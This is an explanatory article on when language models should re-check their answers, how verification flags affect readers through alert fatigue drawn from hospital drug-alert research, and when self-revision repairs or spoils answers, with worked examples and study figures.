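# When a model should check its own answer, and when its warnings stop being heeded

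## Second passes, flags and the ways a check can turn out

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers whether or not the content is right. One remedy is to check the answer before anyone relies on it. A second pass is any check of an answer after a model first produces it. The same model can do the checking, or another model, or a tool such as a search engine. The check may fix an error, make a right answer wrong, or end in a warning to the user. People respond less to warnings when there are more of them or when a larger share are useless. This is called alert fatigue.

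Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what dose of valacyclovir, an antiviral drug, to give a 78-year-old with shingles and a creatinine clearance of 20 millilitres per minute. Creatinine clearance estimates how fast the kidneys filter the blood, and 20 is low. The chatbot answers 1 gram three times a day for seven days, which is the standard adult dose but three times the recommended dose for this patient. GSK's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the manufacturer's official label, sets the shingles dose at 1 gram every 24 hours for a clearance between 10 and 29. The label also reports confusion, hallucinations and acute kidney failure in patients with kidney disease who took more than recommended for their level of kidney function.

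A second pass now reviews the question and the answer together. If it works, it produces a critique, in this case that the dose doesn't account for the patient's kidneys. The system can use the critique to rewrite the answer as 1 gram once a day, and the doctor may never learn there was an earlier version. Or it can keep the first answer and show the user the concern alongside it, as a flag. The doctor then has to respond by opening the label, changing the prescription, or going ahead anyway. Going ahead despite a warning is an override, which may be careless or justified.

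The check can also miss the overdose or reject a correct answer. Suppose the first answer had been right, 1 gram once a day, but the checking model applied the usual shingles regimen of three doses a day and marked the answer wrong. Revising the answer to match would create the overdose. A flag would leave the correct dose in place, and the doctor would spend a minute or two checking the label.

Chatbots do get questions like this wrong. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave the free versions of six chatbots three antibiotic dosing cases, all of patients with acute kidney injury, between July and September 2025. The maintenance doses agreed with the investigators' reading of the literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for the worst chatbot to 94% for the best. When the same investigator repeated the same prompt, the dose was often different. These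 cases were harder than the shingles one, since even experts work with ranges for patients this ill, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. After each answer, the investigators asked how the chatbot had arrived at it, and sometimes that question alone changed the recommendation.

### Where the checker gets its view

Second passes differ mainly in what information the checker has. The kind that needs the fewest resources asks the same model, in the same conversation, to look again. Correction that uses no outside resource is usually called *intrinsic*, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, contrasts it with *external* correction, which can use a knowledge base or a web search. In intrinsic self-critique, then, the same model reconsiders its answer with no new evidence. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the limit of this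 approach as circularity in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how models use verbal feedback. If the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, more reflection by that model will not supply the missing fact.

Models can also fail to correct errors that they are able to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue writing. To measure the "blind spot", it divides the success rate on errors in the model's reply by the success rate on errors in the user's message, and subtracts the result from one. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning. At that average, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in the user's message would correct about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait"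 after the error removed most of the gap, so the models had an ability to correct errors that they weren't using.

Two things limit what that experiment can show about second passes. The model was continuing its own turn, without being asked to review anything, and the errors had been inserted deliberately. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them back as the user's text, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

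Still, the result suggests an easy improvement, which is to give the model its own answer in a new conversation as if someone else had written it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. A review in a fresh session produced an average of 4.5 findings per piece, of which 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 did not. A second review in the original session, with the first still visible, did worse, with 1.1 matches and 4.4 unmatched findings. But a single review in the original session also averaged 1.4 matches, with 4.2 unmatched findings. After Song excluded one run of doubtful origin, the overall difference between the single review and the fresh session was no longer significant, so it isn't clear that a fresh session is better than a first review in the original one.

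A second model with different training may make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up by the same researcher, tested GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models on the same 30 pieces. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly from the mixed pair, so the gain may come as much from using a stronger reviewer as from using a different one. The lightest Gemini model did no better than self-review.

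These figures are somewhat uncertain. Both papers are preprints by a single author, and the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output. An automatic matcher decided which findings counted, and nobody audited its decisions by hand. It compared findings with Korean text, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have undercounted Claude's findings in this comparison.

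*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in medicine. Its benchmark draws on real consultations between general physicians and specialists, and it compares three arrangements of frontier models: one model revising its own advice, a second model revising the first one's, and an integrator merging several independent answers. Teams of models from different developers did better than self-review by a single developer's models. However, some teams brought no improvement, and the gains depended on a strong model producing the final answer.

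The remaining kind of second pass consults something outside any model, such as a drug label, a database or a test that runs the code. In the study by Hambrick and colleagues, Claude proposed 320 to 400 milligrams of meropenem a day for a 10-kilogram toddler and stated that this came to 13 to 17 milligrams per kilogram per hour. The true figure is 1.3 to 1.7, a slip that any careful rereading can catch. The larger error is the dose itself, which amounts to 32 to 40 milligrams per kilogram per day when the literature supports 80 to 120. A checker that does not already know the literature cannot find this error by rereading and has to look up the dose.

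A source can settle whether an answer is right only if the checker reads the source correctly. Tayal and colleagues note that models may receive accurate tool output and still draw the wrong conclusion about what caused an error. The valacyclovir label, for instance, reduces the dose for shingles at a clearance of 30 to 49 but not the dose for a first episode of genital herpes, so a checker that reads the neighbouring row by mistake will change a correct answer to a wrong one.

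### Running a check and showing its result

Besides choosing how to check, whoever builds the system has to decide whether to run a second pass on a given answer, and whether to show the user the result. These two decisions are easy to confuse. A rule that makes the first decision, based on the query and the first answer, is called a gate.

A silent check uses computation, adds some delay and may change the answer. A flag uses computation and adds delay too, but it leaves the answer unchanged and takes up the user's attention. The difference matters most when the check is wrong, as with the mistaken objection that the kidney patient needs three doses a day. If the system treats the objection as provisional and looks up the label before acting on it, it will drop the objection and lose only a little computing time. If the system shows the objection, the doctor has to look up the label. A critic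 that raises many poor concerns can therefore be tolerable if the system filters them, but not if it shows them to the user.

If a model silently changes a right answer to a wrong one, the doctor sees nothing to question. How often revisions harm or help depends on the kind of check and has to be measured. Sometimes the first answer and the revision are both defensible, as with antibiotic doses in the critically ill, and a silent revision then hides a disagreement the doctor might have wanted to know about. How often to run a check and how much of its findings to show are separate decisions, and evidence about one does not settle the other. A designer can reasonably check every answer and show almost nothing, or check few answers and show most of what the check finds.

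### How often a report of an error is right

Judging either decision requires four rates. The base rate is the share of answers that contain an error of the kind the check looks for. Recall is the share of those errors that the check finds. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free answers in which the check reports an error. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, and it is the rate readers experience, because they see only the reports.

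Precision depends on the other three. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A hypothetical critic has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. If it checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, it finds 40 of the errors. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct answers, so 40 of its 135 flags are right, a precision of about 30%. If 300 of the answers were wrong instead, the same critic would find 240 errors and flag 70 correct answers, and its precision would be about 77%.

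| Out of 1,000 answers | 50 wrong | 300 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors reported | 40 | 240 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 60 |
| Sound answers reported as wrong | 95 | 70 |
| Sound answers passed | 855 | 630 |
| Precision | about 30% | about 77% |

A doctor who received these reports as flags would find most of them useless in the first case and most of them useful in the second, and might well conclude that the critic had improved, when the only change was that more of the answers were wrong. About 1% of the answers without a report are wrong in the first case and nearly 9% in the second, so the lack of a report is weaker evidence that an answer is correct in the second case, even though the reports themselves are more often right.

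When errors are rare, low precision comes almost entirely from false alarms on the many sound answers, so reducing false alarms helps more than catching more errors. With 50 errors in 1,000 answers, raising recall to 100% lifts precision only to about 34%. Reaching 77% precision at the original recall would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to roughly 1.2%.

Real base rates span much of this range. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases for the best system in their main comparison and 24.6% for the worst. The imaginary critic would have a precision of about 19% on the best system and 72% on the worst, assuming it could spot the errors. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a test that the advice should have recommended but didn't, and a critic that looks only for false statements would miss most of those.

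The base rate also varies with the query. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, scored 1,600 answers from four chatbots about the medication of 100 elderly patients. For three of the four, the potential for harm rose as kidney function worsened, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.48. The answers date from October 2024, and only eight patients had severely reduced kidney function, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown. The direction is plausible, because an answer that ignores kidney function does no harm if the patient's kidneys work well.

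False-alarm rates are hard to find. Every piece in both of Song's experiments contained planted errors, so the reviewer had no sound pieces on which to raise a false alarm in the sense used here. The experiments instead give precision per finding, which was 31.5% for the fresh-session review. That figure is probably too low, because the scoring counted real flaws that nobody had planted as reviewer mistakes.

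A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The same standard applies to critics, and it is distinct from precision. The critic above would be well calibrated if it gave each report 30% confidence when 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, but badly calibrated if it still gave each report 30% when 300 were wrong. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. A model that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but its user can't tell from that which answers to distrust.

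In tests by Hambrick and colleagues, Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers and ChatGPT in none of its 18. Agreement with the literature was 69% for Claude and 50% for ChatGPT. The investigators recorded only whether a chatbot admitted doubt, so they did not measure calibration, but a warning on every answer or on none could not have helped a doctor tell the good doses from the bad. Severity labels are slightly more useful. In Song's comparison of reviewers, the models from other developers marked 70% of their real findings and 55% of their false ones as major or critical. Showing only those findings would drop three in ten of the real errors they found and still pass on more than half of the false alarms.

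## What alert fatigue is and how strong the evidence for it is

Most research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where software was warning doctors long before chatbots existed. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software checks the order against a database and shows a warning if, for example, the dose looks too high or the drug interacts with another one the patient takes. The research for van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) began after physicians at a Rotterdam hospital complained that many of these alerts were useless and admitted that they often dismissed them unread. Van der Sijs describes alert fatigue as a mental state in which alerts take up so much time and mental energy that people ignore the important ones along with the rest.

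Researchers mostly study behaviour because hospital records don't show anyone's mental state, but doctors can dismiss warnings for several reasons besides fatigue. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts". People who worry about alert fatigue have this kind of failure in mind. But a doctor can make the same click with good reason, for example to dismiss an interaction warning when the patient has taken both drugs for years without trouble.

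General overload is a separate problem. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) described pagers, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages competing with the software for their attention. A doctor that busy might miss a warning even if it were the only one all week, so removing useless alerts would do little to help.

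Automation bias is the opposite error, in which someone accepts a machine's output without checking it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call over-reliance on automation a recognised source of bad outcomes. The same person can make both errors, dismissing warnings and assuming that an order without one is safe.

Bedside monitors also sound alarms, and PSNet cites 187 warnings per patient per day in one hospital's intensive care units. But Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue for treating such alarms separately from software alerts, since they come from different sources and call for different actions. A flag on a chatbot's answer is more like a software alert, because both are written messages about a decision.

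### What override rates can and can't show

The best-known figure in this field is that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. It comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of literature up to 2004. Only nine of its 17 papers gave numbers on overriding. The 49% is the low end for definite drug-allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, where the rate rose to 73% over five years. The 96% is for alerts about medium-severity interactions in Boston primary care.

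The range also leaves out some lower figures. In one hospital, doctors overrode only 27% of the most serious overdose alerts. In a Canadian study, doctors overrode 35% of interaction alerts, but the reviewers excluded that figure because the study counted some interactions under a separate heading for toxicity.

A later review, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies, a few of which were also in the earlier review. Other hospital records show rates near the top of this range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians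 at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts across all patients. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug that doctors ordered.

None of this proves fatigue, because a fully attentive doctor would also override most alerts if most of them were useless. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% of overrides of drug interaction alerts. These ranges are probably wide partly because the studies developed their own criteria for what counted as appropriate.

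*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers then examined eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode the most. Even in this group, they judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, but the rest exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

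Harm seems to be much rarer than overriding. In three studies in the 2006 review, adverse events followed 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of those studies also measured preventable adverse events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in the other.

A recorded reason doesn't show that the doctor thought about the alert either. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons clinicians select, and in the Saudi hospitals 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. In *Understanding handling of drug safety alerts* (van der Sijs, van Gelder and colleagues, 2010), physicians working through simulated cases mostly handled the alerts correctly, but often for incorrect reasons. An override rate therefore includes both careful and careless decisions, and some of the careless ones happen to be right.

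A high override rate also doesn't show that a hospital can safely remove an alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked physicians and pharmacists about 24 alerts that doctors often overrode. Turning them off across the hospital proved problematic, partly because physicians differ in what they know about drugs, so an alert that a cardiologist doesn't need may still be useful to a surgeon.

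### Overload or desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two mechanisms for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive so many alerts, or do such complicated work, that they can't sort the relevant from the irrelevant. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect because someone has seen it many times. Removing useless alerts should help with overload, while desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

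*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 drug alerts. If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts should have accepted a smaller share of their alerts. The researchers couldn't review a million alerts by hand to find the useless ones, so they used repeated alerts as a stand-in. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year.

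Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit and when more of them were repeats, but the amount of work made no difference. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them on average, compared with 26.7% for those who received fewer. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower rate.

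A 30% drop in acceptance is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number clinicians accept. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit, close to the study's median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them. On this estimate, a fourth reminder would lower acceptance to 14%, and a fifth to just under 10%. The average number accepted per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.49. This calculation assumes that the added reminders cause the drop, but the study relied on differences between clinicians that were not randomly assigned.

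Other results fit overload less well. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which the researchers attributed to some unmeasured difference, such as having patients who take many drugs. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, too few to show much of a decline. If they overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode its repeats for the same patient 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% if they first accepted it. That could be fatigue, but it could equally be a doctor sticking to a sensible decision about that patient.

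The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six newly launched reminders and looking for an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline. Only one showed this pattern, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Its decline probably reflected the season, since patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then fell slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

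Six reminders are not many, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands a year, so they may have stopped paying attention to new ones before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. PSNet's primer defines alert fatigue as desensitisation, a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Desensitisation may occur with only some alerts.

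Evidence from removing alerts also needs care, because the override rate can fall even if staff pay no more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If pharmacists accept 7 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always override, they will accept 7 of the remaining 50, an override rate of 86%, without changing their behaviour.

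To show alert fatigue, a study has to find that people respond worse to useful alerts when they are mixed with useless ones. One chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite comes close. Experts judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that had arrived at the same time.

### What doctors say about their own fatigue

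Interviews can reveal mental states that records don't show. Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospital sites in 2024 and 2025. The doctors described not noticing alerts, dismissing them after recognising a title or colour, and struggling to work out what an alert meant. They consistently found the struggle tiring. Quick dismissals often didn't feel like fatigue to them, even though these dismissals count towards the override rate and can let a dangerous order through.

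Some doctors reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts. One said that the hospital's system produced no effective alerts, so doctors didn't rely on them and there was "no fatigue involved". This would be an advanced case of alert fatigue if the term is defined by behaviour, but it might not count under van der Sijs's definition, which requires alerts to drain time and energy. The hospital has the same problem under either definition, because its doctors would ignore a correct alert.

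The doctors complained about repetitive or irrelevant alerts and about several arriving at once, which agrees with what Ancker and colleagues found in their records. The doctors rarely blamed the total number of alerts. New doctors also watched colleagues click alerts away and did the same. These are self-reports from volunteers at urban hospitals, and they don't show how common each experience is.

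### Compliance and reliance

Laboratory experiments avoid a difficulty that hospital studies can't, because the experimenter decides which alarms are true. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a sorting task that resembled running a production plant, with a warning light that was valid for some students and not for others. Students partly adjusted to the light's quality but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout. The results suggested that trust in a warning system has two parts, a distinction Meyer developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

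Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means holding off when it is silent, as when a pilot attends to other work because no alarm has gone off. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent. These two rates can differ, as they did for the imaginary critic that checked 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Only 30% of its reports were right, but 99% of the answers it passed were sound. A sensible reader would treat each report with some doubt and largely trust the critic's silence.

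People do adjust how often they heed warnings to how often the warnings are right, though not always sensibly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The rest responded to nearly all or nearly none. If readers did the same with the critic's reports and couldn't tell good ones from bad, they would act on 30% of them and catch about 12 of the 40 real errors it had found. With 300 wrong answers and a precision of 77%, they would catch about 186 of the 240 errors found. Matching makes more sense when some reports look more credible than others than when all look alike, because in that case either every report is worth checking or none is.

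Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the harm caused by false alarms and by misses. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge failed 40 times in 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, while others had a spoken alarm that was perfect, missed 32 of the failures, or gave 32 false alarms. The researchers told students with a faulty alarm which kind of error to expect.

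| Alarm | Failures it announced (of 40) | False alarms | True alarms students acted on | Average response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 96% | 0.41 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0.37 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 93% | 1.69 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students knew that any alarm they heard was true, and they responded about as fast as students with the perfect alarm. But they relied on the alarm less, since they had to watch the gauge themselves, and they tracked the target less well.

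False alarms damaged both. Students still acted on 93% of the true alarms, but they checked the gauge first and took nearly twice as long as students with no alarm. They also tracked the target poorly while the alarm was silent, even though this alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and so conclude that the whole system is bad. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues' *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study with a simulated drone, similarly found that false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks.

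The groups were small, about eight students each, and other experiments have found that misses also reduce compliance a little. But the experiment does show that false alarms can make people respond worse to true alarms, which we can't tell from hospital override rates alone. Responses worsened even though 40 of the 72 alarms were true, a precision of 56%.

### From hospital alerts to flags from a language model

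People who warn against showing too many flags often point to hospitals. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Many of the flags that a language model produces will be wrong or of no use to the reader.
2. People respond less to warnings when many of them are useless.
3. Someone reading flags on a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a doctor reading alerts.
4. Hospital override rates show how far the response can fall.
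5. So readers will come to ignore most flags, including the ones that matter.

How many flags are useless depends on the system's design. Most findings in Song's fresh-session reviews matched no planted error, though a system could filter out many of the wrong ones before showing any. Correct flags can be useless too. Some of the repeated reminders in New York were presumably correct, and a flag to consult a doctor about every dose may be correct each time but give the nurse no useful information.

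The claim that useless warnings weaken people's response has the best support, with evidence from both laboratory experiments and hospital records. But the experiments made it unusually easy to learn which warnings were false. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to tell students whether they had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a drug dose may never find out whether a warning was mistaken. They might go on trusting poor warnings for a long time, or dismiss good ones after a single obvious false alarm.

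The comparison between chatbot users and doctors is the weakest part of the argument, partly because a language model can give its reasons. The critique of the valacyclovir dose can include the patient's creatinine clearance and the limit on the label, and a doctor can check both in a minute. Giving reasons should help, since the 2006 review found that clinicians complained of alerts whose clinical consequences were unclear, but they also complained that alerts were too long. One of the junior doctors in Australia paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, and a paragraph of explanation may require the effortful interpretation that those doctors found most tiring.

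Wrong reasons can also persuade people. A fluent objection that the kidney patient needs three doses a day might lead a doctor to change a correct prescription, which would be automation bias rather than fatigue. Newton and colleagues raise this possibility for AI-based alerts, which clinicians may accept automatically if the alerts are usually right. Their participants had used only rule-based alerts, so the interviews can't show how often this happens.

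Another difference is that a model's warnings can vary in wording. The junior doctors dismissed many alerts after a glance at the title or layout, which is harder to do when a model words each flag differently. Readers might then pay more attention to each flag, or they might tire sooner because they have to read every one to find out that it makes a familiar point. The New York test of desensitisation can't show which is more likely, because its reminders were fixed.

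Most chat users also see fewer warnings than the median clinician in the New York study, who received over 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. This makes overload less likely but doesn't rule it out. In New York, the number of reminders in a single visit had a measurable effect but the amount of work did not, so an answer with five flags might overload even a reader who asks only one question a week. Distrust can also arise without thousands of warnings, as Dixon and colleagues found in a session of 100 half-minute trials.

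Hospital override rates are poor evidence for how much readers' responses to a model's warnings will decline. The rates include many overrides that experts judged appropriate, and they come from software that interrupts doctors while they work. A user who closes a flag after checking the label and finding the dose correct has used the flag properly, but a log would record the same click if the user had never read it. A product team that saw users dismiss 90% of flags would know there was a problem, but not whether it lay with the flags or the readers.

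The argument therefore supports only the more limited conclusion that if a model's flags are often useless and readers can tell, they will probably act on fewer of the good ones or take longer over them. We can't infer the size of this effect in chat from hospital figures. Kenyan trials of a language-model safety check and studies of how developers respond to automated review comments are more directly relevant. The cleanest test would show the same correct flag to two groups of readers, one that had previously seen mostly useful flags and one that had seen mostly useless ones, and compare how many in each group corrected the error.

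## When a model's second look repairs an answer and when it spoils it

Silent revision avoids alert fatigue, but it can spoil a right answer without the reader noticing. Researchers can measure this risk for intrinsic self-critique by using questions with a single right answer and counting how many wrong answers the second look repairs and how many right ones it spoils.

### When revising pays

The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, with a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%. Revision repairs 8 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones, a net gain of 4. If the model had started with 95 right answers, revision at the same rates would repair 2 and spoil almost 5.

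Writing *A* for the accuracy of the first answers, *R* for the recovery rate and *H* for the harm rate:

change in accuracy = (1 − *A*)*R* − *AH*

The change is zero when (1 − *A*)*R* equals *AH*. Solving for *A* gives the break-even point:

*A\** = *R* / (*R* + *H*)

Revising every answer raises accuracy if the model's initial accuracy is below the break-even point and lowers it if the initial accuracy is above. In the example, the break-even point is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%.

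In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the answers that a range of models repaired and spoiled. Four of the results are below, with break-even points calculated from the counts. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about short passages.

| Model and benchmark | First answers right | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even point | Change in accuracy (points) |
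|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |

The two Llama models repaired the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one spoiled right answers at more than three times the rate of the larger. The smaller model still gained 25.5 points because more than four in five of its first answers were wrong, and revision repaired 381 of them while spoiling 44 right ones. The larger model started at 89.3% accuracy, repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. It would have had to spoil fewer than 4.2% of its right answers to gain anything. Olmo repaired a much smaller share of its errors than either Llama model but gained on BoolQ because it rarely changed a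 right answer.

A break-even point applies only to one combination of model, task and instruction, so revision doesn't necessarily hurt other models that start above the small Llama model's 65%. A stronger model will have different rates, since its remaining errors are probably harder to repair and it may be less likely to drop a right answer.

The equation also gives a spoiled answer the same weight as a repaired one. The DeepSeek model in the table repaired 130 answers and spoiled 44. A company that gave each spoiled answer three times the weight of a repair would count that as a slight loss.

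### Results for 29 open models

Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause, a test of whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model has a result on every benchmark. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. First answers on BoolQ were already 78% to 91% correct, which helps explain why revision lowered accuracy most often there.

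Some changes were large. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. That is worse than guessing on yes/no questions, so part of the fall may come from answers that the scoring program couldn't parse.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. One was a neutral request to double-check, two urged the model to keep its answer, with differing force, and two urged it to switch. On average, all five lowered accuracy, and the neutral request lowered it least. When the instructions urged switching more forcefully, the additional answers they spoiled outnumbered the additional answers they repaired. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, and the other two benchmarks might show a different pattern.

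There are reasons to treat Zhang's figures with caution. The models are fairly small by current standards and include none of the leading commercial systems. They also ran under different procedures. Some had to reply "keep" or "change", while others wrote out their reasoning and then received a separate request for a short answer. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision because the procedure kept nearly all its first answers, 432 of them by default.

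Some starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-72B solved only 40.9% of the GSM8K problems, while several smaller models solved more than 85%. At least one run allowed only 256 tokens (word fragments), which may be too few to finish some problems. If other runs had similar limits, some of the apparent repairs may have come from a second chance to finish the calculation. Zhang could check only two of the 82 combinations against item-by-item records and describes the comparison of revision policies as exploratory.

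### From Self-Refine to reasoning models

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its own output over several rounds, which could improve the result. Later that year, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks without outside feedback.

One explanation is that some of the earlier gains relied on an answer key, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). If a system revises only the answers that a key marks as wrong, the harm rate is zero, so revision can't lower accuracy, but a real user has no such key. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could correct a reasoning error if someone pointed to it, but were poor at finding it themselves.

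Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) have since tried to train models to correct themselves using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Tsui tested a simpler method, training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections. This reduced the model's blind spot for errors in its own replies by 76%.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. A 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek reached the right answer on 91.6% of school arithmetic problems when the planted error was in its own reply and 88.9% when the error was in the user's message. The Llama model it was built from had a blind spot of 69% on the same problems. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical examples in ordinary training sets contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that mark a change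 of direction, while typical examples in two reasoning sets contained 30 and 170.

Reasoning models may correct themselves before the user sees an answer, which would leave less for a second pass to repair. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for these corrections in the working of eight open reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to mark each point where the working reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

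More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points to accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they would have had more to correct.

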